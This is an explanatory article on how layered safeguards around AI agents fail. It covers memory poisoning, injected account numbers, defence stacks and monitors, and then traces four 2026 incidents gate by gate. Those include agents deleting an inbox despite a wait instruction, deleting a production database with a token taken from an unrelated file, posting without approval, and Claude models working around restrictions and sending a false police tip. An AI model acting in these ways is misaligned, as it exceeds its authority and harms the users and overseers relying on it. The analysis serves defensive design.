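The gates remain dependent on each other unless at least one checks the facts against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as by contacting the bank or phoning the restaurant. A second model reading the same page would be a much weaker check. Checking with an outside source takes time and sometimes causes a booking to fail, since a new restaurant may have no trusted record and nobody may answer the phone before the deadline.

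### Standing permissions that remove a check

A standing permission spares the user from answering the same question every week. But the user never sees the actions it covers, so the confirmation request catches none of the harmful ones. If three independent gates each miss 10% of harmful actions, losing this one raises the share that passes from 0.1% to 1%.

The loss is larger in Qwen Code and, for most rules, in Claude Code, because a call that the user's rules allow also bypasses the checker. One click on "always allow" can then remove both the user's review and the checker's. In the illustrative stack, this raises the share that passes to 10%, a hundred times the original figure.

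The permission may also stay in place after the tool changes. Anthropic warns that this can happen with a tool hosted on someone else's server, whose behaviour can change after the user has approved it. A user who allowed a restaurant connector because it only made free bookings may still be allowing it when it starts taking deposits. A locally installed tool can be kept at one version, though the user then has to review each update.

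The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only for a specific task and revoking them immediately afterwards. It notes that this is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, which is one of the main reasons to have an assistant. A less burdensome design lets a standing permission skip the confirmation request but keeps the checker and the card's spending cap. The drawback is that the checker will occasionally block something the user has already allowed.

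### Approvals that later gates take at face value

A gate may have to decide from a summary of earlier work, and the summary can make an unverified claim look like an approval. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested this with 40 actions that were acceptable only with verified authorization, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each checker received a note that another agent had asserted the action was authorized, with the claim marked "unverified". In a second version, the note said only that the action was authorized.

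| Checker | Risky actions approved with the "unverified" note | Approved with the bare claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% |

Some of the other models approved nearly everything even with the warning, so their approval rates could hardly rise. Most of the eleven models are small or old, so these effect sizes may not carry over to current products.

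The warning can be lost without an attacker removing it. Hu passed the notes through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage. The share of risky actions that three checkers approved then rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. With a more faithful summariser, the warning's wording survived 98% of the time, but two checkers still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization first and mentioned the missing verification in a separate sentence at the end.

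Telling checkers to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but it made one more vulnerable and made another refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends that software keep the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that no model can lose it by rewriting the text. Hu didn't build such a system, and every component that passes the claim along would have to preserve the field. A visible warning can also make a model too cautious. With one in place, Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 safe requests as well as the risky ones.

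An approval can also cover less than a later gate assumes. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared approval records for programming commands with what the commands did. In 40 of 111 cases, the explicit record left out at least one kind of effect, such as changing a file or using the network. Knowing what such commands normally do reduced this number to 17, and inspecting the project's configuration reduced it to 13. In the dinner example, a record that the user approved "reserve a table" doesn't cover a later charge to the card, so a payment check shouldn't treat it as consent to one.

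The researchers then had software predict a command's effects and add them to the record before anyone approved it. On 17 new workflows, this cut the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. But the policy they tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including 9 where the command did nothing beyond what the original record covered. A narrower rule would have required another approval in only 7 cases, but would have missed some of those it was meant to find.

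Payment histories have a similar weakness. If a rule allows payments to any account the user has paid before, one payment to the attacker's account will allow more. A bank's record proves that a payment happened, but somebody still has to confirm that the money reached the restaurant.

### People who relax because a checker is present

The formula for gates in series uses a fixed miss rate for each person, but people adjust their effort. Automation researchers call it complacency when a person monitors an automated system less than they should and misses a failure. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. People catch more of an automated system's errors when it is less reliable, but in one study they still caught fewer than when they did the task by hand.

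A related effect, called social loafing, can appear when people check each other's work: they put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier research that found no loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and found that a poor partner could even make people work harder. A good checker may therefore weaken the human gate more than a mediocre one, as long as the user can tell how good the checker is.

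Suppose a user working alone would miss 30% of harmful actions. Someone then adds a checker that misses 50%, and the user, assuming the checker has dealt with the risk, misses 80% of the harmful actions that reach them. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, which is worse than the user alone. If the checker missed only 10% and the user still missed 80% of the rest, the total would be 8%, much better than the user alone and slightly better than the checker alone. These figures are invented too, but some checkers in the tests described earlier missed well over half of the out-of-scope actions.

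Checkers can in turn rely on people, by referring doubtful actions to the user. In Yang's test, one model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 9.8% if referrals count as misses and 1.4% if they count as catches, which assumes that the user refuses every referred action.

Evidence from AI assistants is less direct. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and they commonly checked only the visible result. Anthropic finds that experienced Claude Code users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising differently, not simply paying less attention. Interrupting works for a long programming job, but it can't recall a message already sent to Ana.

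Developers can leave the checker's verdict out of the confirmation request so that "no problems found" doesn't influence the user's decision. But the user then has to do more work, loses information that is often useful, and still knows that a checker exists. Developers could also insert harmless test requests that the user ought to refuse, and measure how many the user refuses. This would fit the proposal in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) to measure the quality of oversight. But every test adds an interruption, and users may resent being tricked.

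### Poisoned memory that returns in later sessions

Many assistants save notes between sessions so the user doesn't have to repeat preferences. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into those notes. Text on the restaurant's page might include an instruction to remember a particular account for all future deposits at Trattoria Lucia. If the assistant saved this and the user asked for another dinner a month later, the assistant would supply the attacker's account number without opening the page. A gate that checks the current session for hostile text would find none.

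The way an assistant retrieves its notes affects how vulnerable it is to poisoned ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the model requests it. Poisoned notes affected later sessions in both, but Hermes was substantially more vulnerable. Loading less memory reduces the exposure, but the assistant may then miss important information, such as a user's shellfish allergy.

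Even within one long task, software summarises old text to save space, and the summary can hide where an instruction came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) planted a rule in a tool's output telling a programming agent not to touch certain files. A new agent then received a summary of the session and a task that required editing one of those files. It avoided the file in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had given the rule and 6% when there was no rule. An attacker could use such a rule to keep a reviewing agent away from a file that contains malicious code.

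A defence can record each note's origin when the assistant writes it, and refuse to let notes from untrusted sources authorize consequential actions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested such a system on eight models. Poisoned notes triggered harmful actions in 51–61% of cases without the defence, even after eight intervening sessions, and in none with it. The system also blocked all 1,152 attempts using four attack methods from other researchers, and the assistant completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

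That protection covers only the assistant's actions. A poisoned note can still bias its answers, so the assistant might keep recommending the attacker's restaurant. The system also needs to let the user promote a note to trusted status, since removing this option made the agent less useful. Each promotion requires another decision from a user who may approve it by habit.

Simpler filters that inspect notes as the assistant saves them are less dependable. *MemPoison* (2026) found that their protection drops sharply when an attack does more than plant a plainly false note, such as by spreading the poison over several notes or keeping it dormant until a certain situation arises. No memory system in *MemoryDojo* (2026) was immune, and adapting the planted text to how memory works raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

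### One agent's output treated as trusted by another

Larger systems divide a job among several agents. A coordinating agent might send one subagent to search for restaurants and another to handle the payment. This can improve safety, because the search agent can read hostile pages without access to the user's card. But Anthropic warns that the benefit disappears if the coordinator trusts a subagent's report more than it would trust the page itself. The coordinator could then accept an instruction in the report that it might have rejected on the page. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this as another confused deputy, in which an agent with few privileges gets an agent with more privileges to act for it.

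*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of coordinating models and harnesses. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal, such as following a planted instruction, and the other three worked for the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the coordinator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. In tasks where the coordinator had to consult all four, a safer answer was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

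Labels influenced which subagents the coordinator consulted. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to the coordinator's own model family, it obtained the risky answer nearly three times as often. But following risky advice didn't always lead to harm. Kimi-K3 followed it in 92% of the contradicted cases, yet had the lowest harm score of the 16 models. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed substantially, though not perfectly, with those of human experts.

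Hiding the subagents' identities helped most consistently of the three defences the team tried. It prevents the coordinator from favouring a familiar name, but also from sending a difficult job to the subagent best suited to it. Having the coordinator verify before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence to check.

In a stricter design, each agent treats every report from another agent as untrusted and accepts only fixed fields, such as a time or a yes-or-no answer. The agent that pays would still need the user's authorization, whatever the search agent reports. This limits what the search agent can pass on, and checking everything takes time. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that after one agent proved unreliable, some models began rechecking the others too, so one unreliable agent can add checking across the whole system.

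### Whether more layers help

If an added gate can only block actions, and everything else stays the same, it can't increase the number of harmful actions that pass. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two gates with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ* between their misses:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

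If two gates each fail 10% of the time and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both fail together 1% of the time when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Correlation reduces the benefit of the second gate, but the gate still helps as long as it catches some of what the first one misses.

Adding gates also increases false blocks, because any gate can stop a legitimate action. Three independent gates that each wrongly block 5% of authorized actions together block 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Real stacks can block more than their gates' separate results would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a chat model, and the full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

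In an agent, everything else often doesn't stay the same, because one defence may rewrite the text that the next one reads. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 66 arrangements of 13 defences against prompt injection, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model. These are some of the results on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent and FIDES:

| Arrangement | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attacks that succeeded |
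| --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Two defences: marking outside text and restricting tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Four defences: marking text, two cleaning steps and an action check | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The four-layer stack stopped every standard attack, largely because it stopped nearly everything, including ordinary tasks. It failed 38 ordinary tasks, 30 of them because of how the defences interacted. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. The first defence added marker characters to the title, which made it long enough for a cleaning step to examine. That step removed "Help" as a possible instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Cleaning the text before marking it fixed the problem.

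Extra layers didn't protect better against attackers who knew the defences, either. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each whole stack, 8% succeeded against the two-layer stack and 8% against the four-layer stack. The comparison is inexact because the attacks differed. Both stacks still helped, since the same attacks succeeded 18% and 14% of the time, respectively, with the defences removed.

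Repairing the connections between defences helped the four-layer stack more than adding another layer could have. After the researchers preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, the stack completed 35% of ordinary tasks and still blocked every standard attack. This was a large improvement, but the simpler stack was still far more useful.

A gate's position can also leave it with almost no effect on the outcome. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined a gateway that sends uncertain inputs to a language classifier. Across 25,000 test prompts, the classifier's verdict could change the outcome for at most 152. All 152 were attacks, so its only possible effect was to let some of them through. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier made hardly any difference.

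Chen and colleagues also let a model search for attacks on the complete stacks, with up to five attempts per task. It got past every stack at least once, succeeding in 1 of 10 tasks against the two-layer version and 1 of 10 against the four-layer version. The attacks it chose often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link. A false account number for Trattoria Lucia would look just as ordinary, so adding more layers that inspect the wording of the page would probably not stop it.

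## Four incidents traced gate by gate

In 2026, one AI agent sent a stranger to its user's home, another deleted a researcher's email, a third posted bad advice that led to a data exposure at Meta, and a fourth deleted a company's database and backups. No one has reported that an attacker was involved in any of these incidents.

Some of the facts come from logs or from people on both sides. Others rest on the word of a user or a company with a reason to shift the blame. In three of the cases the agent also explained its actions. These explanations are weak evidence of cause because a language model writes them from the text in its context. That text may show when the model sent a message, but the model has no separate record of why it did. An angry question also tends to produce an apology, which may not identify the real fault.

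### Muse and the keyboard

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's assistant, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup while Robb was away.

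Most of the times below come from a message Muse wrote to Robb that night. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of that message, which Robb posted.

| When | What happened | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the sale | Robb chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages | Robb, after going through the activity with Meta |
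| During the sale | Muse accepted an offer, sent the address and arranged the pickup | Robb, with screenshots |
| About 9:15 pm | The buyer reached the building and messaged several times | Muse |
| 9:27 pm | Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account | Muse and Robb |
| 9:38 pm | The buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating | Muse |
| Late that night | Robb learned of the visit | Robb |

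The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*. That fits the 23 minutes in Muse's version, so Muse's times are probably right. Its explanation of the false reply, "my auto-reply", is harder to assess because it could mean a stored template or could just be a convenient phrase.

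A clear account of the permission took about three weeks to emerge. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first responded that in similar reports Muse had always turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb objected that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Singleton's statement concerned other users and didn't settle what had happened to Robb. At that stage, it was unclear whether Muse had ignored a limit or acted within a permission it already had.

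The second explanation now looks right. Robb had provided his building's address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. EconoTimes reports that, after examining the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that answering questions about a keyboard and inviting a buyer to his building needed separate permissions. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls".

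Both positions can be true, since the software enforced the setting and the setting covered more than Robb meant to allow. The first gate to fail was therefore the confirmation request that created the standing permission, and it failed before any buyer had written. Neither side has published the wording of that request, so outsiders can't judge how misleading it was.

Once the permission existed, the later gates were unlikely to stop the messages. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel, which controls what Muse sends out, prompts the user only when no policy authorizes an action. Sentinel's log isn't public, but its design suggests that it treated "Allow Always" as authorization and let each message through. The models that check for prompt injection had none to detect, because where to collect a keyboard is an ordinary question for a buyer to ask. Meta's bug bounty pays up to $130,000 for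 a prompt injection that affects one user, as Sheasha explains, but Robb's address was disclosed without one.

The sale also fell outside Meta's examples of sensitive actions, which are sending an email and making a purchase, because Muse was selling and used Marketplace messages. An email with the same address and appointment would have carried the same risk, so a rule that depends on the tool treats two equivalent disclosures differently.

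Robb had expected Muse to ask him on its own initiative, which was the last chance to stop the pickup, but it didn't. Muse still had permission to message the buyer after the plan failed, and it told Robb that it had apologised from his account and offered to try again another day. Robb then told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That instruction makes a repeat less likely, but unless he also changed the setting, the software would still have allowed the messages. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

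Muse made a clearer mistake with another item. Robb had set a minimum price, and Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Because Robb had stated the limit, there is no dispute here about what his permission covered. Meta acknowledged the error to Grantham-Philips but didn't explain it. Code could enforce a minimum if every offer went through a tool call with a separate price field. If Muse negotiates in free text, a checker has to read each message and recognise which number is an offer.

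Meta plans to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer, according to Robb. That would help, but even a careful reader would still have to foresee every conversation the permission will cover. It would work better for Muse to ask for confirmation before it first gives a buyer the address. This would interrupt Robb once per sale, and Muse could still answer questions about the keyboard by itself. When asking, Muse could tell him that a stranger wanted to come to his building at about nine that evening. People approve many requests they should refuse, but Robb knew he wouldn't be home and would have had that in mind when he read the request.

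Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson replied that a user must switch on both an Apple security setting and a Muse connector for this, and Aten says he granted neither. Aten and Meta disagree about whether he gave permission at all, while Robb and Meta disagree only about what an existing permission should have covered. A log of permissions, with the time and exact wording of each request, could settle both questions.

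### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She wrote on X that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. OpenClaw began deleting messages anyway. Gizmodo reports that it continued while she pleaded with it to stop, and that she had to scramble to halt it. She calls the incident a "rookie mistake" in 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

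Gizmodo writes that OpenClaw deleted all of Yue's emails, while Axios writes that it deleted files from her Mac. Yue's own posts are the closest thing to a first-hand record, and they describe email. In the screenshots she posted, the agent referred to hundreds of emails. Axios may have reported files because OpenClaw was running on her Mac.

Yue also offered the most likely cause. Her inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to make room, and it dropped her instruction to wait. This would explain why the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, where the conversation never grew long enough to need condensing.

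Her explanation is an inference. The condensed text would show whether the instruction had survived, but Yue didn't publish it. In the earlier experiment on summarised programming sessions, agents nearly always still obeyed the user's rule, but a single sentence may well be easier to lose among thousands of emails.

OpenClaw's own explanation doesn't show whether it lost Yue's instruction or ignored it. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it, which points to disobedience rather than a lost instruction. But her question had just put the instruction back into the conversation, so the agent could have given that answer in either case.

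The distinction matters less for the choice of gate. Yue had given OpenClaw access that included deletion, and had limited it only with an instruction to the model. The instruction ruled out deletion and required the agent to come back for approval. When the agent stopped following it, both protections failed, because no code held the deletions until she answered.

A permission checker might not have helped much. If it read the same condensed conversation, it would have seen that the user wanted to tidy her inbox, but it would not have seen any instruction to wait. It could still have stopped a mass deletion because it looked dangerous, but if it judged each email separately, each deletion would have looked routine.

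The only gate left was Yue herself. She noticed the deletions and told OpenClaw to stop, but her messages went to the same model that was doing the deleting. The next section covers controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

Read-only access would have prevented the whole incident with almost no drawback. Yue had asked for suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to delete anything. After seeing the list, she could have deleted the messages herself or given the agent permission to delete that batch. A read-only access token also stays read-only when the software condenses a conversation.

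### Advice on Meta's internal forum

A month later, an AI agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without touching any of the data. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, a colleague asked the agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong. An employee followed it and, Gizmodo reports, exposed a large amount of sensitive company and user data to staff not cleared to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours.

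Meta confirmed that it had rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*. A spokesperson said that the agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate guidance, that changes people later made caused the exposure, and that no user data was mishandled.

The first gate to fail was approval before posting. It is unclear from public reports whether the software was meant to hold the post for approval and malfunctioned, or whether the agent was only expected to ask and nothing enforced this.

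The next gate was the employee who read the agent's answer and could have caught the mistake before acting on it. The employee had the authority to change access to the data and did so on the agent's advice, so the agent needed no dangerous permission of its own. This resembles a confused deputy problem in which the employee is the deputy, misled by a mistake instead of an attacker.

Posting the answer publicly may have made it more persuasive. Had the reply been private, the colleague who had asked for the analysis would have read it first and might have found the error. On the forum, other employees could reasonably have assumed a colleague had already checked it. Nobody has published the thread, so how the employee judged the advice is unknown.

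The change to the access settings was the last chance to prevent the exposure. Either the change needed no second approval, or the approver also missed the problem. Detecting and fixing the exposure, by whatever means, then took about two hours.

Meta is right that a person made the change, but its account understates the agent's part. The agent posted without authorization, and without that post the employee would not have had the advice to follow. Meta's statement that no user data was mishandled also doesn't rule out exposure, because data can be open to people without clearance even if none of them opens or misuses it. A log of who viewed the data during those two hours would show how much harm followed, but Meta hasn't released one.

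Holding the post for approval would have required the least effort, a single click, but it might not have worked because the colleague could have approved an answer that looked plausible. Requiring a second approval for any change that opens user data to more people is slower, but it checks the step that caused the harm. It would also catch the same mistake if the bad advice had come from a person. Since such changes are presumably much rarer than forum posts, the extra work should be modest.

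### PocketOS and one token

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, which customers depended on, and its backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It had no suitable credential for that, so it searched for one and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single deletion request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

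PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live storage. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the same request deleted them. Crane's most recent other copy was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

Several gates stood between the agent and the database, at least on paper.

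| Gate | What it did | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions against destructive actions | Failed to stop the agent | The model could ignore them |
| Confirmation request in Cursor | Never reached Crane, by his account | Unclear from public accounts |
| Separation of testing from live systems | Didn't contain the agent | The token worked in both |
| Limits on the token | Allowed the deletion | The token carried full authority |
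| Confirmation or delay at Railway | Didn't apply | This route to deletion had neither |
| Backups | Disappeared with the database | They were in the same volume |

The instructions were the first of these to fail on the day. But the token had been too powerful since PocketOS created it, which is why one bad decision did so much damage. If the token had been limited to domains, Railway would have refused the agent's request. The missing limit on the token was therefore the first failure of an enforced gate.

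The separation between testing and live systems depended on the agent having no credential for the live systems, and the backups depended on nobody deleting the volume they were stored in. This was a common-cause failure because a single token was enough to bypass both protections, which had looked separate.

Crane says he had no warning that a token for managing domains could delete a database, and that he would never have kept it where he did if he had known. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described it as a fully permissioned token that the agent had used on an older interface. That interface lacked the delay that Railway applied to deletions elsewhere, and the company has since added one. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but, as in Robb's case, differ on whether a user should have known how much a permission covered.

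The agent also admitted fault when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the testing environment, hadn't checked, and had broken the rules it was working under. That may be accurate, but an agent could have written much the same thing to an upset user after any wrongful deletion. Railway's records can show which request arrived, with which token and for which volume, but not what led the model to send it.

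A permission checker might have done better here than in the other three cases. Checkers are best at catching clearly dangerous commands, and deleting a storage volume with a credential from an unrelated file looks dangerous whoever asked for it. But in Anthropic's test, Claude Code's checker missed about one in nine such commands, which is too many if it is the last defence for a company's only live database.

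The easiest remedy would have been a token without permission to delete storage, which managing domains never required. But only Railway could offer such a token, and Crane says it didn't offer that restriction for tokens of this type. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. It could also have stored a recent backup with another company, which wouldn't have prevented the deletion but would have made it far less serious.

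### The four cases compared

For each incident, the table lists the gate that would have taken the least of the user's time and reduced the assistant's usefulness the least. The forum entry is the least certain because little is public about how Meta approves changes to data access.

| Case | First gate to fail | How the failure spread | Cheapest gate that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
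| Muse and the keyboard | The request that created the "Allow Always" permission | Later messages, including the one with the address, needed no new approval | One confirmation before giving a buyer the address |
| Yue's inbox | An instruction to wait, with no enforced gate behind it | Losing one sentence removed both the ban on deleting and the duty to ask | Read-only access to the inbox |
| Meta's forum | Approval before posting | An employee with more authority than the agent acted on its advice | A second approval for opening user data to more people |
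| PocketOS | The limit on what the token could do | One credential reached the live system, and one volume held both the data and the backups | A token that could manage only domains |

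## Stopping the assistant, withdrawing access and undoing harm

If a harmful action passes every gate, the user can still limit the damage by noticing it, stopping the assistant, withdrawing its access and reversing what it did. The order of these steps matters because some actions can be reversed for only a few seconds.

### A bad payment in a normal log

An action log records each tool call with its time, arguments and result. For the dinner, it might contain these lines:

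```
Thu 14:10  open_page  Trattoria Lucia, deposits          done
Thu 14:12  send       to Ana: "Friday at 19:30?"         done
Thu 14:31  pay        account TL-4471, 40.00 dollars     done
```

The last line would look the same whether TL-4471 belonged to the restaurant or to an attacker who had planted the number on its page. The token was valid, the amount was within the limit and the payment service accepted the call. Security staff often look for failed logins and refused requests, but an assistant that misuses its own authority produces neither. In the exercise where Claude sent out a colleague's cloud credentials, the instruction came from an employee and, according to InfoQ (2026), looked plausible.

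A more useful log would also record where each argument came from and which rule or approval let the call through. The user, or a program, could then search for payments to account numbers that came from a web page. The harness should write the log and keep it where the assistant can't change it. But a detailed log is also another copy of the user's private data, and it helps only if someone reads it. For payments, an alert from the bank may work better, because it reaches the user's phone without relying on the assistant.

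### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and didn't say how many incidents it had found or how often they occurred (*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

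One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an automated test told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

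The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Such gaps are the usual weakness of lists of forbidden actions. Anthropic attributes most of the disclosed behaviour to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, but thinks the model was only producing example content in this case.

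The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic had a record of it all along but didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, although a note in its report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They also had a record of the tip all along, but their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

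Part of the explanation is the order in which Anthropic searched. According to Rijo, the company looked for severe incidents before milder ones. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

A search of past transcripts can miss even severe incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The scan found three but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet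 access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also modifying its training, but acknowledges training alone isn't enough yet.

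When Anthropic tested new monitoring tools on the cases in the report, the tools blocked every one. This was a modest test, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Cutting off internet access is more dependable, but an assistant that has to book a restaurant needs that access.

### A stop message and a stop control

A user who sees the assistant doing something wrong will probably type "stop". Like "ask me first", this is only an instruction to the model, which may not read it until the current tool call has finished. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email kept going after she told it to stop. A stop control acts on the software around the model, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

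| What the user does | What it stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types "stop" | Whatever the model agrees to stop | Everything, if the model ignores the message |
| Ends the process | All further tool calls from that process | Requests already sent, and separate processes such as scheduled tasks |
| Cancels the access token | New requests to that service | Actions on other services, and sometimes requests with a short-lived token issued earlier |
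| Blocks the card | New charges | Payments the bank has already approved |

Closing the app may not stop the assistant, withdraw its access or undo any harm, since assistants like Muse keep working in the cloud. Someone running an assistant on their own computer can shut the computer down, but a user of a cloud service needs the company to provide a way to end the process on its servers. That control should also end any subagents and cancel scheduled tasks.

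The damage from a repeated action grows with the time it takes to notice and stop it. If an assistant deletes *r* emails per minute, the user notices after *a* minutes and stopping it takes another *b* minutes, the assistant deletes *r*(*a* + *b*) emails. At 30 emails per minute, a user who notices after four minutes and then spends six telling the model to stop loses 300 emails. With a stop button that works in five seconds, the user loses about 120. Most of those are deleted before the user notices, so a faster button wouldn't save them.

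Software can react sooner than a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. But it has to recognise the problem first, and an email sent to the wrong friend doesn't resemble an escape attempt. Stopping also came too late at PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database.

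A sudden stop can leave a task half finished. For example, Ana may have an invitation for Friday while the restaurant has no booking. The user needs to check the log to see which calls went through, and may still want the model's help with cleaning up. It is safer to end the process first and then start a new session with read-only access for the cleanup.

### Permissions that are hard to take back

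Ending the process doesn't remove the assistant's access, so the next session may start with the same permissions. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. The six include Progent, AC4A and MiniScope, but MiniScope and one other system allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help a user whose assistant misbehaves partway through a long session. Two further proposals learn rules from the user's decisions and don't let the user prevent or reverse that learning.

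These are mostly research designs, and a developer could add a way to revoke permissions before releasing a product. But Michael and Roesner also found a serious gap in a released product, Claude Cowork. Once a user had let a session read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when the researchers reopened it. The text of the permission request had suggested otherwise. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently remove the permission only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. The tests were run in early summer, so Anthropic may have changed this since.

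The problem affects more than one company. Michael and Roesner cite a review of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, which found missing or deceptive options for revoking access. It also found permissions taking effect that were broader than the ones users chose during an interaction.

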